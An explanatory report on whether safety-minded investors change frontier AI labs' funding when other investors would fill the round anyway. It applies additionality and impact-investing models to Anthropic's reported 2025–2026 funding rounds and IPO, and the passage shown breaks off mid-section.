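# Does safety-minded money change an AI lab when other investors would fill the round anyway?

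## What additionality means and how AI labs raise money

Frontier AI labs, the companies that build the most capable AI models, pay for much of their research and computing by selling shares to investors. Most of these investors want only a financial return. A few also fear that advanced AI could do enormous harm, and invest partly in the hope of making it safer. Whether their money changes anything depends on what would have happened without it.

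Suppose a lab has decided to sell $100 million of new shares, and investors have already asked for $300 million worth. The lab offers $10 million of the shares to a software entrepreneur who thinks AI could end in catastrophe. If she accepts, the lab sells $10 million less to some venture capital funds than it would if she declined. Either way, the lab raises $100 million and can spend it on the same chips and salaries.

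Additionality is the part of an outcome that would not have happened without the investment. The counterfactual is what would have happened if the investor had stayed out. If other investors would fill the round anyway, the lab raises the same sum in both cases, so the safety-minded investor's additionality is zero when measured by money raised. It may be above zero on other measures, because she holds shares and collects profits that would otherwise have gone to a fund, but showing that those differences matter requires a separate argument.

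### Where the idea comes from

The word "additionality" comes from fields where people pay for a result and have reason to doubt that their money caused it. A company that buys a carbon offset pays someone else to cut emissions and counts the cut against its own. If the wind farm it paid for would have been built anyway, the payment didn't reduce emissions. *Additionality* (Breitenfellner and Gohm, 2025), a policy note on green finance, describes how certifiers try to guard against this. Under schemes such as the Clean Development Mechanism, assessors check whether a project could survive financially without selling credits, whether it faces other barriers it could not overcome alone, and whether it goes beyond common practice in its sector or region. The note cites research that found many approved projects would have gone ahead without the revenue from credits, even with these checks.

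Development finance has the same problem. Public banks offer cheap loans and guarantees to draw private investors into projects they would otherwise avoid, and critics worry that the public money sometimes replaces private money that would have come anyway. The problem may be worse with green bonds. Breitenfellner and Gohm cite an analysis of American green bonds by Lam and Wurgler, who found that only 2% of the proceeds paid for projects with new green features. The rest went to existing debt or projects already under way.

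The counterfactual is what would have happened without the investment, which can differ from the situation before it. Suppose a lab hires fifty safety researchers in the year after our entrepreneur buys her shares. She can claim credit only for those the lab would not have hired without her; evaluators call the rest deadweight. Nobody can observe the counterfactual, so any estimate rests on indirect evidence, such as who else was bidding and what they would have paid. Breitenfellner and Gohm accept this and still think the question is worth asking, because every claim about cause and effect involves this kind of uncertainty.

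### Brest and Born's three parameters

Impact investors buy into businesses for a social or environmental benefit, usually alongside a financial return. In *When can impact investing create real impact?*, published in the Stanford Social Innovation Review, Paul Brest of Stanford Law School and Kelly Born (2013) applied the additionality test to these investors. Brest and Born doubted the promise, made by many funds at the time, that a client could earn the full market return and do good with the same dollar. They divided impact into three parameters.

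*Enterprise impact* is the social value of what the business produces and how it operates. Their example is a maker of anti-malaria bed nets. Counting the nets is easier than finding out whether malaria fell because of them or because of a vaccination drive in the same district.

*Investment impact* is one investor's financial contribution to that value. An investor has this impact if it provides "more capital, or capital at lower cost" than the business would otherwise get, and the business can put more capital to good use.

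*Nonmonetary impact* is what investors and others contribute besides money, such as technical advice, introductions, a signal to other investors that the business is sound, or pressure on the company to keep to its mission. Acumen Fund, for instance, took a board seat at an Indian ambulance company and pressed for changes that raised usage among the poorest residents.

An investor's impact depends on enterprise impact. Giving extra money to a business that does no good does no good either, and Brest and Born add that an investor should weigh the harms a business causes against its benefits. For most of their article, they assume that the business is worth supporting. With an AI lab, that assumption is disputed, because more money might pay for better safety research, a faster race to dangerous systems, or both. This report uses "sign uncertainty" to mean not knowing whether more money for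 a lab makes the world safer or more dangerous.

Investment impact depends largely on whether the investor makes a concession, meaning that they accept worse terms than a purely commercial investor would. The longer version of Brest and Born's Stanford Social Innovation Review article, *Unpacking the Impact in Impact Investing*, gives the example of a one-year loan of $10,000 to a clinic. At the market rate of 8%, the clinic would pay $800 in interest. A concessionary lender charges 3%, or $300, in effect giving the clinic $500. Brest and Born hold that a loan like this has investment impact almost by definition, though they warn that subsidies can also keep badly run firms alive and squeeze out better ones.

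An investor who wants the full market return has a harder time showing that their money makes a difference, because if the deal is good, ordinary investors should want it too. Brest and Born argue that such an investor can make a difference only where something keeps ordinary investors away: they don't know about the business, they wrongly think it too risky, the deal is too small to justify the legal work, or they see no way to sell their stake later. They think the investor makes no difference in the market for large listed companies. In an example very close to the AI case, they find it hard to credit any impact to an environmentally minded investor who "elbows his way into a clean-tech fund" that other investors would have filled.

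Brest and Born, replying to readers in the Stanford Social Innovation Review, made two clarifications that matter for a company raising money over several years. First, they were judging investments, not classifying people as impact investors. Second, the verdict on an investment can change with the circumstances. Someone who backs a firm that commercial investors ignore may have a large effect, while the same person buying the firm's shares after it has become popular may have almost none. Brest and Born thought an investor who has brought a firm to that point has succeeded and should look for the next one.

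### The dispute over the word

The article annoyed a good part of the field. NextBillion's *Impact Investing 2.0* (2013) counted replies from more than 18 practitioners. Some did not object to the test. Gill and McCreless, of Root Capital, which lends to small agricultural businesses, wrote that the impact section of their due diligence already begins with questions about the borrower's other sources of credit. Sterling Speirn, of the W. K. Kellogg Foundation, wanted to widen the test. His foundation had invested in a school-meals company and used what it learned about food policy in its grants, and he counted this learning as another kind of additionality. Audrey Choi thought it more useful to ask how to bring about change at scale, whoever gets the credit. Heidi Patel later asked whether an investment must fill a gap in a company's funding at all, since a portfolio of investments that don't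 might still show other asset managers what is possible.

Brest returned to the subject in a 2014 Stanford Social Innovation Review piece, which criticised a G8 task force for leaving additionality out of its main report. He now said an investor could achieve additionality either by providing capital that the enterprise could not otherwise get on such good terms, if at all, or by providing significant non-financial help, including keeping the enterprise true to its mission. He proposed traffic-light labels for investment products, with red for most shares in listed companies and for firms that commercial investors find equally attractive. Between red and green was a wide yellow category, in which an investment will probably do little if the firm already attracts plenty of commercial capital.

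Luther Ragin of the Global Impact Investing Network, an industry body, replied in the Stanford Social Innovation Review comment thread. He wrote that additionality can have "different (sometimes co-mingled) meaning" and addressed only the version about new capital. He quoted a colleague, Amit Bouri, who had argued that a strict test would penalise success, because once many impact investors compete for the same deals, each could be replaced by another and none would count as additional. Brest replied in the thread that having another impact investor ready to step in does not remove anyone's additionality. He doubted additionality when "ordinary commercial investors who have no social goals" would have funded the whole enterprise.

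The two sides disagreed less than they seemed to. Ragin had quoted only the first half of Brest's test, and the second half already covers the board seats and long-term commitment that Ragin later praised. Providing new capital is one way to be additional, and Breitenfellner and Gohm report that the literature now treats financial and non-financial additionality as separate types. The network's real objection was to a rule that investors must show some kind of additionality before they can call themselves impact investors. Speirn's learning return is hard to count as additionality, because it benefits the investor first and helps others only if the investor then acts differently.

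Brest's answer to Bouri doesn't settle whether to judge additionality for each investor or for the group. If two safety-minded investors compete for the last place in a round, neither makes a difference alone, because the other would have taken the place, but together they may keep out a commercial fund.

### How a lab sells its shares

A private company usually raises money in rounds, which are separate sales of shares labeled Series A, Series B, and so on. A lead investor negotiates the price and main terms with the company and typically buys a large part of the round. Other investors then join on those terms. Big rounds can have several leads. Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, named six for its Series H, including the investment firms Coatue and GIC. The total for that round also included $15 billion that large cloud-computing companies had committed earlier, so the size of a round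 can overstate how much new money it raised.

The price follows from a valuation. Say the lab in the opening example has 90 million shares, and it and the lead investor agree on $10 a share. The company is then worth $900 million before the new money arrives, which is its *pre-money valuation*. It issues 10 million new shares for $100 million, and its *post-money valuation* is $1 billion. In general, if V is the pre-money valuation and I the sum invested, the new investors together own

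I / (V + I)

of the company, here 100/1,000, or 10%. Our entrepreneur's $10 million buys 1%.

The company now has more cash, but its existing owners hold a smaller fraction of it, which is called *dilution*. A founder with 27 million shares goes from 30% to 27%. If the lab had negotiated a pre-money valuation of $1.9 billion, it would have raised the same $100 million by selling 5% of the company instead of 10%. For a lab, a higher share price is therefore the equivalent of the lower-cost capital that Brest and Born describe.

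All of this concerns new shares. An investor can also buy shares from someone who already owns them, such as a former employee. The money then goes to the seller, not the company, and nobody is diluted. Brest points out that buying millions of AT&T shares on the stock market will not connect one more phone user, because the money goes to another investor.

A round is *oversubscribed* when investors ask for more shares than the company is selling at the set price. This can happen because the company and the lead investor normally agree on the price before most of the other bids arrive. The lab in the example could respond by raising the price, selling more shares than planned (an *enlarged round*), or keeping to its plan and cutting back investors' orders.

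If the lab cuts back, it has to choose which investors to cut. The lead investor's share is usually settled early, and earlier investors often have a contractual right to buy enough to keep their percentage. The founders are fairly free to choose who gets the rest. They may prefer a fund that can bring customers or help with hiring, a chip supplier, or a wealthy individual who won't interfere. They may also want a few owners who share their worries about AI, which is how our entrepreneur could get an offer in a round that was already full.

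### Safety-minded investors

In this report, safety-minded capital is money invested in an AI lab by people whose stated motives include reducing the risks of advanced AI. Commercial capital is money invested for financial return alone. The two are hard to separate in practice because nearly everyone who buys shares in a lab also wants to make money.

Jaan Tallinn, a co-founder of Skype who led Anthropic's first round, is the clearest case of a safety-minded investor. "I want to displace money that doesn't care," he said in Semafor's *The co-founder of Skype invested in some of AI’s hottest startups*. In the same interview he judged that the plan had failed. Anthropic and other labs he had funded had not signed an open letter calling for a six-month pause in AI research, and he thought labs were now moving so fast that even the conscientious ones could not keep control. He had doubts about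 Anthropic from the start, because another lab might also increase competition and speed up development.

Dustin Moskovitz, a co-founder of Facebook, also invested in Anthropic in 2021. He co-founded Open Philanthropy, a large funder in the effective altruism movement, and according to Newsio he signed a public statement that called the risk of extinction from AI a global priority. His signature shows that he is concerned about this risk, but not why he bought the shares. Some institutions also fit the definition. EA Forum's *Macroscopic Ventures* describes a nonprofit that works to reduce existential risks and invested in Anthropic's first two rounds.

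Sam Bankman-Fried, the founder of the cryptocurrency exchange FTX, backed several efforts to reduce AI risk, and FTX put $500 million into Anthropic. When FTX collapsed, its creditors had first claim on any profits from the stake, whatever Bankman-Fried had intended for them. Fortune reports that the sale of the stake brought in $884 million, which went to repaying FTX's customers.

Intentions are a poor guide to effects, since investors can also do good without meaning to. Brest and Born point out that investors who cared only for profit helped bring telephones to much of the developing world. They grant that people are more likely to achieve effects they intend, so motive is some evidence. But $10 million buys a lab the same number of chips whether it comes from Tallinn or a hedge fund.

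Displacing money that doesn't care, as Tallinn puts it, is what Brest and Born's clean-tech investor did when he took a place in a fund that others would have filled. Brest and Born saw no impact in his investment because they were looking at how much capital the fund had. Tallinn's plan can work only if who holds the shares affects something else, such as how the lab behaves or where its profits go.

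## What happens to a funding round when one investor stays out

Suppose the lab in the opening example has grown a hundredfold. It is selling $10 billion of new shares, investors have bid for $60 billion, and it offers $100 million of the shares to the same entrepreneur, who has also grown richer. The money she adds is the difference between what the lab raises if she accepts and what it raises if she declines. The rest of her cheque is displacement, because it takes the place of money that others would have put in:

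cheque = money added + money displaced

If the lab would raise $9.96 billion without her, she adds $40 million and displaces $60 million. She could add more than she pays if her name persuaded other people to join a struggling round. The lab might then raise $150 million more because of her, and displacement would be minus $50 million. That is unlikely in a round with $60 billion of bids. The split between money added and money displaced depends mainly on what the lab does with the shares she turns down.

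### A round of fixed size

In the simplest case, the lab will sell $10 billion of shares at a fixed price. The other investors have bid $59.9 billion. If she invests, they get $9.9 billion of shares, or 16.5 cents' worth for each dollar they bid. If she declines, they get the full $10 billion, or 16.7 cents' worth. As in the smaller round, her $100 million replaces the same amount from other investors and doesn't increase the total the lab raises.

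Her absence would leave a gap only if almost $50 billion of other bids disappeared. Some of those bids are probably inflated, since investors who expect the lab to cut their orders have a reason to ask for more than they want. But even if only a quarter of the $59.9 billion were genuine, the lab would have about $15 billion to choose from.

When a funding round might fall short, an investor can count the chance that the lab will need her money as part of her impact. If there is a 2% chance that the lab would end up $100 million short without her, she adds $2 million on average. When investors want six times as many shares as the lab is selling, that chance is close to zero.

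### A round that grows with demand

Suppose the lab first planned to sell $7 billion of shares and raised this to $10 billion when it saw the bids. To keep the arithmetic simple, suppose it enlarged the round by the same amount for every dollar of bids above $7 billion. Bids exceeded the plan by $53 billion and the round grew by $3 billion, which is 5.7 cents per dollar. Without her bid, the lab would have sold about $5.7 million less, so she adds $5.7 million and displaces $94.3 million.

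Few labs would follow such a smooth rule. A lab is more likely to choose between round numbers, such as $8 billion and $10 billion. A single bid of $100 million will then almost never change the decision, but when it does, it changes the total by $2 billion. The average effect might still be near $5.7 million, even though nearly every investor of her size would have added nothing.

The founders might instead tell her that they will sell $10.1 billion rather than $10 billion to make room for her. She adds the full $100 million only if they wanted her in particular and would otherwise have stopped at $10 billion. If they just wanted another $100 million, they would have taken it from the investors they were about to turn away had she declined.

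Money that an investor adds to this round may also reduce the size of a later one. A lab that raises an extra $100 million in spring may need $100 million less in autumn. In that case, her investment gets the lab the money six months earlier, which may help if it is waiting to buy chips, but is worth much less than an additional $100 million.

### When the price adjusts

The lab could also respond to the $60 billion of bids by raising its share price until investors want only $10 billion of shares. Each cheque then slightly raises the price and lowers the lab's cost of capital, the return it has to offer investors.

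How much she adds depends on two elasticities, which measure how strongly each side responds to that cost:

- eD is the percentage by which the lab increases the sum it raises when its cost of capital falls by 1%.
- eS is the percentage by which the other investors reduce the sum they supply when the return on offer falls by 1%.

As an illustration, eD = 0.5 describes a lab whose spending plans depend little on its share price, and eS = 9.5 describes investors who have plenty of other places to put their money.

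At the old price the other investors were already supplying all the money the lab wanted, so her $100 million is surplus. The share price rises, and the cost of capital falls by some percentage x. The lab now takes eD times x percent more, and the other investors supply eS times x percent less. Between them, these two changes have to absorb her cheque:

(eD + eS) × x% × $10 billion = $100 million

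Since eD + eS is 10, x is 0.1. If investors previously required a return of 20% a year, they now accept 19.98%. The lab raises 0.05% more than before, which is $5 million, and the other investors supply 0.95% less, which is $95 million.

The same steps work for any small cheque c in a round of size Q. The cost of capital falls by the fraction c / [Q × (eD + eS)]. The money added is eD × Q times that fraction, and Q cancels out:

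share of the cheque added = eD / (eD + eS)

The remainder, eS / (eD + eS), displaces other investors' money. The formula assumes that other investors supply nearly the whole round. If she supplied a third of it, they would have less money to withdraw, and a larger share of her money would add to the round. The table applies the formula to her $100 million.

| Lab's response (eD) | Other investors' response (eS) | Added | Displaced |
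|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 9.5 | $0 | $100 million |
| 0.5 | 49.5 | $1 million | $99 million |
| 0.5 | 9.5 | $5 million | $95 million |
| 0.5 | 2 | $20 million | $80 million |
| 2 | 2 | $50 million | $50 million |
| 0.5 | 0 | $100 million | $0 |

If eD is zero, the lab wants $10 billion whatever it costs, so the answer is the same as for a round of fixed size. If eS is zero, other investors have put in all they ever will, as with the neglected businesses that Brest and Born thought an impact investor could help. Her money also makes the rest of the round slightly cheaper. A fall of 0.02 percentage points on $10 billion saves $2 million a year, but that saving goes to the existing shareholders, who give up a little less of the company.

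The best evidence on how other investors respond comes from the stock market. In *The Impact of Impact Investing*, Berk and van Binsbergen (2025) studied the reverse case, where socially conscious investors sell their shares in companies they consider harmful. The sellers have to find buyers, so the share price falls and the company's cost of capital rises. Some projects that were worth doing at the old cost no longer are.

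Berk and van Binsbergen calculate the change in the cost of capital from three inputs. Socially conscious investing represents less than 2% of American stock market wealth, it targets about a quarter of companies, and the returns on those companies move very closely with the returns on the rest. They get a change of 0.44 basis points, or 0.0044 of a percentage point, which would be $440,000 a year on $10 billion. They also found little effect on share prices when companies entered or left the index that the largest social index fund tracks. They estimate that socially responsible investors would need to make up over 80% of the market for divestment to have a significant effect. Advisor Perspectives' *The Dubious Financial Impact of Impact Investing* (2022) quotes an earlier draft that tied the 80% figure to a change of more than 1% in the cost of capital.

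The effect is so small because large portfolios of approved and disapproved shares are close substitutes, so eS is very high. In Knowledge at Wharton's *Engagement Better Than Divestment for Dirty Companies*, van Binsbergen says some investors will hold more of the disapproved shares "for almost no inducement". In the worked example, one investor with 1% of a round moved the lab's cost of capital by 2 basis points, over four times the effect that Berk and van Binsbergen calculate for all socially conscious investors together. An eS of 9.5 is therefore low by stock market standards, and if it were higher, she would add less than $5 million.

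A private lab differs from a listed company in ways that might lower eS. There are only a few frontier labs, so a fund that wants to own part of one can't easily replace it. Its shares are also hard to sell, and a fund may already hold as many as it thinks prudent. Hakenes and Schliephake (2021) find that responsible investing reduces harm in their model if investors are risk-averse and the products have no perfect substitutes. Risk-averse investors want a higher return before they put more of their money into one company, so eS is finite. The product condition matters too, because if customers can easily switch to a rival's AI model, holding back one lab may only move its business to another.

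### Where the displaced money goes

When she adds $5 million to the lab, other investors still have the $95 million they would have put in. A venture capital fund has usually promised its own backers that it will invest in young companies, so it will probably look for another one, perhaps a rival lab. A sovereign wealth fund might buy shares in a chip maker or a toll road. A rich individual might leave the money in the bank.

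Suppose investors who missed the first round try to put $30 million of that money into a rival lab's round. If that round is also full and of fixed size, their money displaces someone else's and the rival gains nothing. If the rival's price adjusts, with the same elasticities as before, the rival raises $1.5 million more and the other $28.5 million is displaced again. The industry's gain depends on how determined the displaced investors are to own part of an AI lab. If they all give up after missing the first round, the industry gains only the $5 million that the first lab gained. If each of them kept bidding until some lab took the money, the industry would eventually gain the whole $100 million, even though the lab she chose gained $5 million.

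A safety-minded investor will often care which lab gets the money. If she invested because she thought this lab more careful than its rivals, any money she displaced counts against her investment when it reaches a less careful lab, but not when it goes to something unrelated, such as toll roads. Displaced money is very hard to trace in practice, because a fund that missed one round may make a dozen other investments that year and may not know which of them it would otherwise have skipped.

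### Adding up the effects

The money added is only one part of what she changes. Her total impact is

vA + O + R + N

where A is the money she adds to the lab and v is the net benefit to the world of each extra dollar the lab has. O is the value of the ownership effect, meaning the change in who holds the shares, votes and contractual rights. R is the value of the returns effect, the good she does with profits that would otherwise have gone to a commercial investor. N is the value of nonmonetary help. If displaced money reaches rival labs, each of them needs its own vA, and v may differ from lab to lab.

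Each of these quantities is measured against what would have happened if she had stayed out. N, for instance, is the help she gives the lab minus the help it would have had from whoever she displaced. If she displaced a chip supplier that would have given the lab early access to new hardware, N could easily be negative.

The capital term, vA, can also be negative. Suppose an extra dollar pays mostly for safety research and does 20 cents of net good. Her $5 million then does $1 million of good. If the dollar mostly speeds up a race and does 30 cents of net harm, her $5 million does $1.5 million of harm. Someone who puts 60% on the first view and 40% on the second gets an expected value of zero (0.6 × $1 million − 0.4 × $1.5 million), even though they are certain the money has some effect. In a round of fixed size, A is zero, so v doesn't affect the sum. This removes one reason to invest for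 people who think the lab does good, and one reason to stay away for people who think it does harm.

The more an investor displaces other investors' money, the less she adds to the lab's funding and the more she changes who owns it. Each dollar she invests in place of someone else's buys shares that they would have held. Her cheque therefore changes ownership most in a full round of fixed size, where it adds no money at all. The change may still be tiny. If the lab is worth $500 billion after the round, $100 million buys 0.02% of it.

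### What the economic models prove

Economists have studied the same problem for companies in general, usually with pollution in mind. People invest responsibly for different reasons, which causes some confusion. Brest, Gilson and Wolfson (2018) distinguish investors who want to own companies that fit their values from investors who want to create social value. The first group need only check how a company behaves, while the second have to cause it to behave differently or produce more, which is much harder.

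Green and Roth (2025), in *The Allocation of Socially Responsible Capital*, model how investors compete to own socially valuable companies. They report that alternatives to the most common social-investing strategies have more impact and earn higher returns. This is possible because an investor who insists on owning good companies bids up the price of those that commercial investors would have funded anyway, and pays extra only for the pleasure of owning them. An investor who seeks impact gives up returns only where commercial investors won't provide the money. Green and Roth also find that a company can sometimes do more good by becoming more profitable than by directly increasing its social value. A plausible reason is that a profitable company can attract commercial money, which frees socially minded investors to fund something else. By this reasoning, an investor who joins a lab's crowded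 round because the lab is responsible is buying a share of a good company that would be funded without her.

Oehmke and Opp (2024), in *A Theory of Socially Responsible Investment*, show what it takes to change a company's behaviour when commercial capital is unlimited. In an example with made-up numbers, a factory owner can use a dirty process that earns $20 million and does $12 million of harm, or a clean one that earns $15 million and does none. The clean process is better for society, with a net benefit of $15 million rather than $8 million. But commercial investors will fund either, so an owner who cares only about money picks the dirty one.

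A socially responsible fund with what Oehmke and Opp call a *narrow mandate* counts only the harm done by companies it owns, so it avoids the factory and buys shares in a company that was already clean. It loses no money, and the factory stays dirty. A fund with an *impact mandate* instead compares what happens if it invests with what happens if it doesn't. It can persuade the owner to switch by making up the $5 million in lost profit, and will do so if it values each dollar of avoided harm at 42 cents or more (5/12). The fund must lose money to do this, because commercial investors only break even and would never offer such terms. Oehmke and Opp prove generally in their model that a fund that breaks even hasn't changed the company's choice.

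*Impact IRR* (2025) cites a study by Barber, Morse and Yasuda, who estimated that investors in impact funds accepted annual returns 2.5 to 3.7 percentage points lower than in other funds. In Oehmke and Opp's model, investors must give up some returns to have an impact, but doing so doesn't prove they had one, since they can also lose money on a company that would have behaved well anyway.

Because socially responsible capital is scarce, Oehmke and Opp derive a *social profitability index* for ranking companies. The index is the fund's gain, meaning avoided harm minus lost money, divided by the amount it must invest. If the fund gives full weight to the factory's harm and must invest $20 million to get the factory to switch, the index is (12 − 5)/20, or 0.35. A company that would be clean without the fund scores zero, while a very dirty one can score well if the fund can get it to change.

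The index also rises with the founder's concern about the harm, because a more concerned founder costs less to persuade. It drops to zero once the founder would choose the clean process unaided. For AI, this means the best investment would be in a lab whose founders are almost willing to put safety first, since investing in a lab whose founders are already willing would change nothing.

That conclusion assumes the founders' good intentions last. Chowdhry, Davies and Waters (2018), in *Investing for Impact*, consider owners who may abandon a social goal once they have the money. Suppose a project costs $100 million and will pay back $104 million in a year, but commercial investors want a 10% return. A grant of about $5.5 million closes the gap, since commercial investors will put in the remaining $94.5 million to get $104 million back. If the owners can commit to the plan, Chowdhry and colleagues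 find that a grant is best, because it uses the least socially minded money, which is scarce.

If the owners of a business can't commit to its social goal, Chowdhry and colleagues recommend that socially minded investors buy part of the business at a premium instead of giving it a grant. Owners who keep a smaller claim on the profits gain less by dropping the social goal, and the premium compensates them for what they sold. This ties up more scarce capital than a grant, so it is worth doing only when the social value at stake is large. Chowdhry and colleagues also recommend payments that depend on measured results. In 2014, Massachusetts raised $12 million from investors including Goldman Sachs for a programme to reduce reoffending, and agreed to pay them up to $16 million if reconvictions fell. A similar contract with an AI lab would need a measure of safety that both sides accepted in advance.

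### A lab that picks its own investors

These models describe companies that need money, or markets in which price determines who invests. A lab with $60 billion of bids for $10 billion of shares doesn't fit either description well. Some bids are unmet because the price hasn't fully adjusted. The formula with eD and eS therefore overstates what she adds, because another investor would take her shares at the same price, as in the round of fixed size.

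The safety-minded investor's bargaining position is also worse than in the models. Oehmke and Opp assume that the company and the fund can write the choice of technology into a contract. A lab and an investor could perhaps do this for a specific safety test, but hardly for a general promise to be careful. The lab also has little reason to sign when it can sell the same shares without conditions. In *A model of strategic sustainable investment* (2024), a private company cuts its emissions to attract money from an impact investor, and has to do so for some time before the money arrives. But the model leaves out commercial investors, which the paper mentions as a possible extension. A company that could turn to them would have less reason to cut its emissions.

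Oehmke and Opp's model assumes that commercial investors just break even, so anyone who pays extra for better behaviour loses money. But a lab that could have charged more is probably selling its shares cheaply. A safety-minded investor could then offer 5% above the set price in return for a safety commitment and might still make a profit, though a smaller one than the other buyers. However, her extra 5% comes to only $5 million, or 0.05% of the round, so a lab that wanted more money for its shares would gain far more by raising the price for everyone.

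The models also treat the investors she displaces as interchangeable, but the founders of an oversubscribed lab can choose their investors. Suppose they set aside $500 million of the round for people who share their worries about AI, and those people bid $800 million. If she declines, her $100 million of shares goes to another safety-minded investor, and the commercial funds get $9.5 billion either way. The lab raises the same sum, and its shares and profits go to much the same kind of owner. If the founders had instead reserved nothing and would have given her place to a hedge fund, her investment would move the whole $100 million of shares from a commercial owner to a safety-minded one. The number of bids is the same in both cases, so to estimate her effect on ownership she would have to know who would have taken her place.

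## Late rounds: more bids than shares

Anthropic raised $108 billion in three private rounds between September 2025 and May 2026, and almost as much again when it went public in November 2026. According to press reports, investors in most of these sales asked for far more shares than they got, so the sales come close to the case in which other investors would fill the round anyway. But the sales also grew during bidding, which shows that a round can be certain to fill without having a fixed total.

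### Rounds that outgrew their targets

According to the first reports on Anthropic's Series F, the company was seeking $5 billion. Asianet Newsable's *Anthropic Raises $13B At $183B Valuation* (2025) reports that strong demand pushed the target to $10 billion. In September 2025 Anthropic announced that it had raised $13 billion at a post-money valuation of $183 billion.

The Series G began four months later. On January 7, Bloomberg Government's *Anthropic Raising $10 Billion at $350 Billion Valuation* (2026) reported that the company was in talks to raise $10 billion, though one source warned that the total might change. By January 27, the total had doubled to about $20 billion, according to a Financial Times story cited in Bloomberg Government's *Anthropic Set to Raise About $20B in Fundraising Deal* (2026). One investor told the Financial Times that Anthropic had seen as much as six times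 the interest it originally expected, according to PYMNTS's *Anthropic in Late Talks on Funding Round Valued at $350 Billion*. On February 12, Anthropic (2026) announced a final total of $30 billion.

Part of that apparent tripling comes from a change in what the total included. Microsoft and Nvidia had already promised up to $15 billion between them, and PYMNTS treated their money as separate from the $20 billion. Anthropic's $30 billion included some of it. The other investors therefore put in between $15 billion and $30 billion, against a first target of $10 billion, so their part of the round grew, but possibly by only half.

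The share price seems not to have changed. January reports put Anthropic's valuation at $350 billion before the new money, and the final valuation of $380 billion, minus the $30 billion raised, is also $350 billion. Anthropic met the extra demand by selling more shares at the price it had already agreed to.

Anthropic (2026) announced on May 28 that its Series H had raised $65 billion at a post-money valuation of $965 billion, including the cloud companies' earlier $15 billion. The announcement doesn't give the original target or the total bids, so it doesn't show how much the round grew. Fortune (2026) described the demand as "relentless" and the competition for existing shares as "rabid".

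The table sets the three rounds beside the November listing. The last column divides the new money by the valuation after the sale.

| Sale | First reported target | Reported demand | New money | Valuation after | Part of company sold |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Series F, September 2025 | $5 billion, then $10 billion | "Strong" | $13 billion | $183 billion | 7.1% |
| Series G, February 2026 | $10 billion, then $20 billion | Up to six times what Anthropic expected | $30 billion | $380 billion | 7.9% |
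| Series H, May 2026 | Not announced | "Relentless" | $65 billion | $965 billion | 6.7% |
| Listing, November 2026 | 825 million shares at $70 to $78 | About seven times the shares on offer | $105.4 billion | About $1.5 trillion | 7.0% |

The sums differ by a factor of eight, but the share of the company sold hardly changes. This may be a coincidence, since there are only four sales and some of the money had been promised earlier. It would also fit a rule in which the founders choose to sell roughly 7% of Anthropic each time and the valuation determines how much cash that raises. Under that rule, an extra bid brings the lab more money only if it raises the price, and in the Series G even a large number of extra bids apparently didn't raise it.

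### Whether one more bid changes the total

Suppose the investor who spoke of six times the expected interest meant six times the first $10 billion target, or $60 billion. Bids would then have exceeded the target by $50 billion. The part of the round open to ordinary investors grew by between $5 billion and $20 billion. If it grew in proportion to the extra bids, each extra dollar bid would have added between 10 and 40 cents to the round, and an investor with $100 million would have added $10 million to $40 million.

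That is probably too generous, because it attributes all of the growth to the bids. Companies and their bankers have a reason to let a low first target reach the press, since a round that beats its target looks like a success. Anthropic's needs were also growing quickly. Its run-rate revenue, a recent month's sales times twelve, was $9 billion at the end of 2025, according to PE Insights' *Investors pile into Anthropic as revenues top $9bn run rate*, and $14 billion when the round closed. A company growing that fast might have raised more even with the same number of bidders.

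How the round ended is better evidence of the last bidder's effect than how much the round grew. If there were $60 billion of bids, Anthropic stopped selling while investors still wanted about $30 billion more at the same price. By then, the number of shares Anthropic wanted to sell limited the size of the round. Removing one $100 million bid would still have left about $29.9 billion of unmet demand.

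High demand could still have led the founders to aim for $20 billion instead of $10 billion in January. But they were presumably responding to total demand, which would have been much the same without one modest investor. The reported totals also rose in large steps, from $5 billion to $10 billion to $13 billion, and from $10 billion to $20 billion to $30 billion.

A big investor who commits early may be harder to replace. PE Insights reports that Coatue and GIC, Singapore's sovereign wealth fund, were leading the Series G and were each expected to invest about $1.5 billion, or 15% of the first target. If either had withdrawn in December, Anthropic might have started with a smaller round or a lower valuation. None of the lead investors in the Series F, G or H is known mainly for worrying about AI risk.

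### The November 2026 listing

In an initial public offering (IPO), a company lists on a stock exchange and sells shares to the public for the first time. Its banks collect investors' orders, together called the book, over a week or two and then set one price for everybody. Anthropic first offered 825 million shares at $70 to $78 each. It then raised both the number of shares and the price, and on November 18 it sold 980 million shares at $83 each, for a total of $81.3 billion, according to Financial Express' *Anthropic’s blockbuster IPO*.

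Another $26 billion came from a private placement, a sale to chosen buyers outside the public offering but at the same price. Head Topics' *Anthropic raises $81.31 billion in record IPO, largest stock-market debut ever* lists the buyers as AMD, Broadcom, Google, Micron, Microsoft, Nvidia and TSMC, all chip or cloud companies. The two sales totaled $107.3 billion. About $2 billion of that went to Anthropic's seven founders, who sold some of their own shares, so the company received $105.4 billion before fees.

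Investors placed roughly $500 billion of orders in Anthropic's IPO, nearly seven times the value of the shares on offer, according to a Bloomberg report relayed in Asianet Newsable's *Anthropic’s Cash Pile Tops Amazon And Nvidia Combined After Record IPO*. Other reports put it at six times. Both may be right, since $500 billion is about seven times the value of the original 825 million shares at $83 and about six times the value of the final 980 million. Financial Express notes that Anthropic has not confirmed the total. Some investors probably also asked for more shares than they wanted.

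The same arithmetic as for the Series G gives a much smaller effect here. At the middle of the first price range, the original offer would have raised $61 billion. The final offer raised about $20 billion more, through extra shares and a higher price, and orders exceeded the original plan by about $439 billion. That is 4.6 cents raised for each extra dollar ordered, so an order for $100 million would have added $4.6 million to the total raised, on average. If half of the orders were padding, the same order would have added about $11 million.

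Even these figures may be too high, because Anthropic seems to have wanted a sale of about this size from the start. Mint's *The biggest takeaways from Anthropic’s IPO prospectus* reported in October, when Anthropic published the prospectus, that the company hoped to sell roughly $100 billion of shares. The final total, including the private placement, was $107.3 billion, about 7% more.

A $100 million order was also small compared with the others. Freedom Bunker's *Anthropic IPO Prices At $83, Raises A Record $107 Billion* (2026), a repost from a finance blog, relays Bloomberg's report of several orders of $10 billion or more. Brad Gerstner, who runs the investment firm Altimeter Capital, said it had asked for $5 billion of stock, its largest request in 20 years, according to WGCU's *Investors scramble for a piece of AI giant Anthropic in blockbuster IPO* (2026). Fifty safety-minded investors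 ordering $100 million each would together have matched Altimeter's request and made up 1% of the order book.

#### The next bidder in line

On November 19 the shares opened at $111.50 and closed at $97.17, 17% above the $83 that Anthropic had charged the day before. These trades are unusually direct evidence of what other investors would have paid. In a private round, outsiders have to guess this, but here bidders who got fewer shares than they wanted could buy more on the exchange the next morning.

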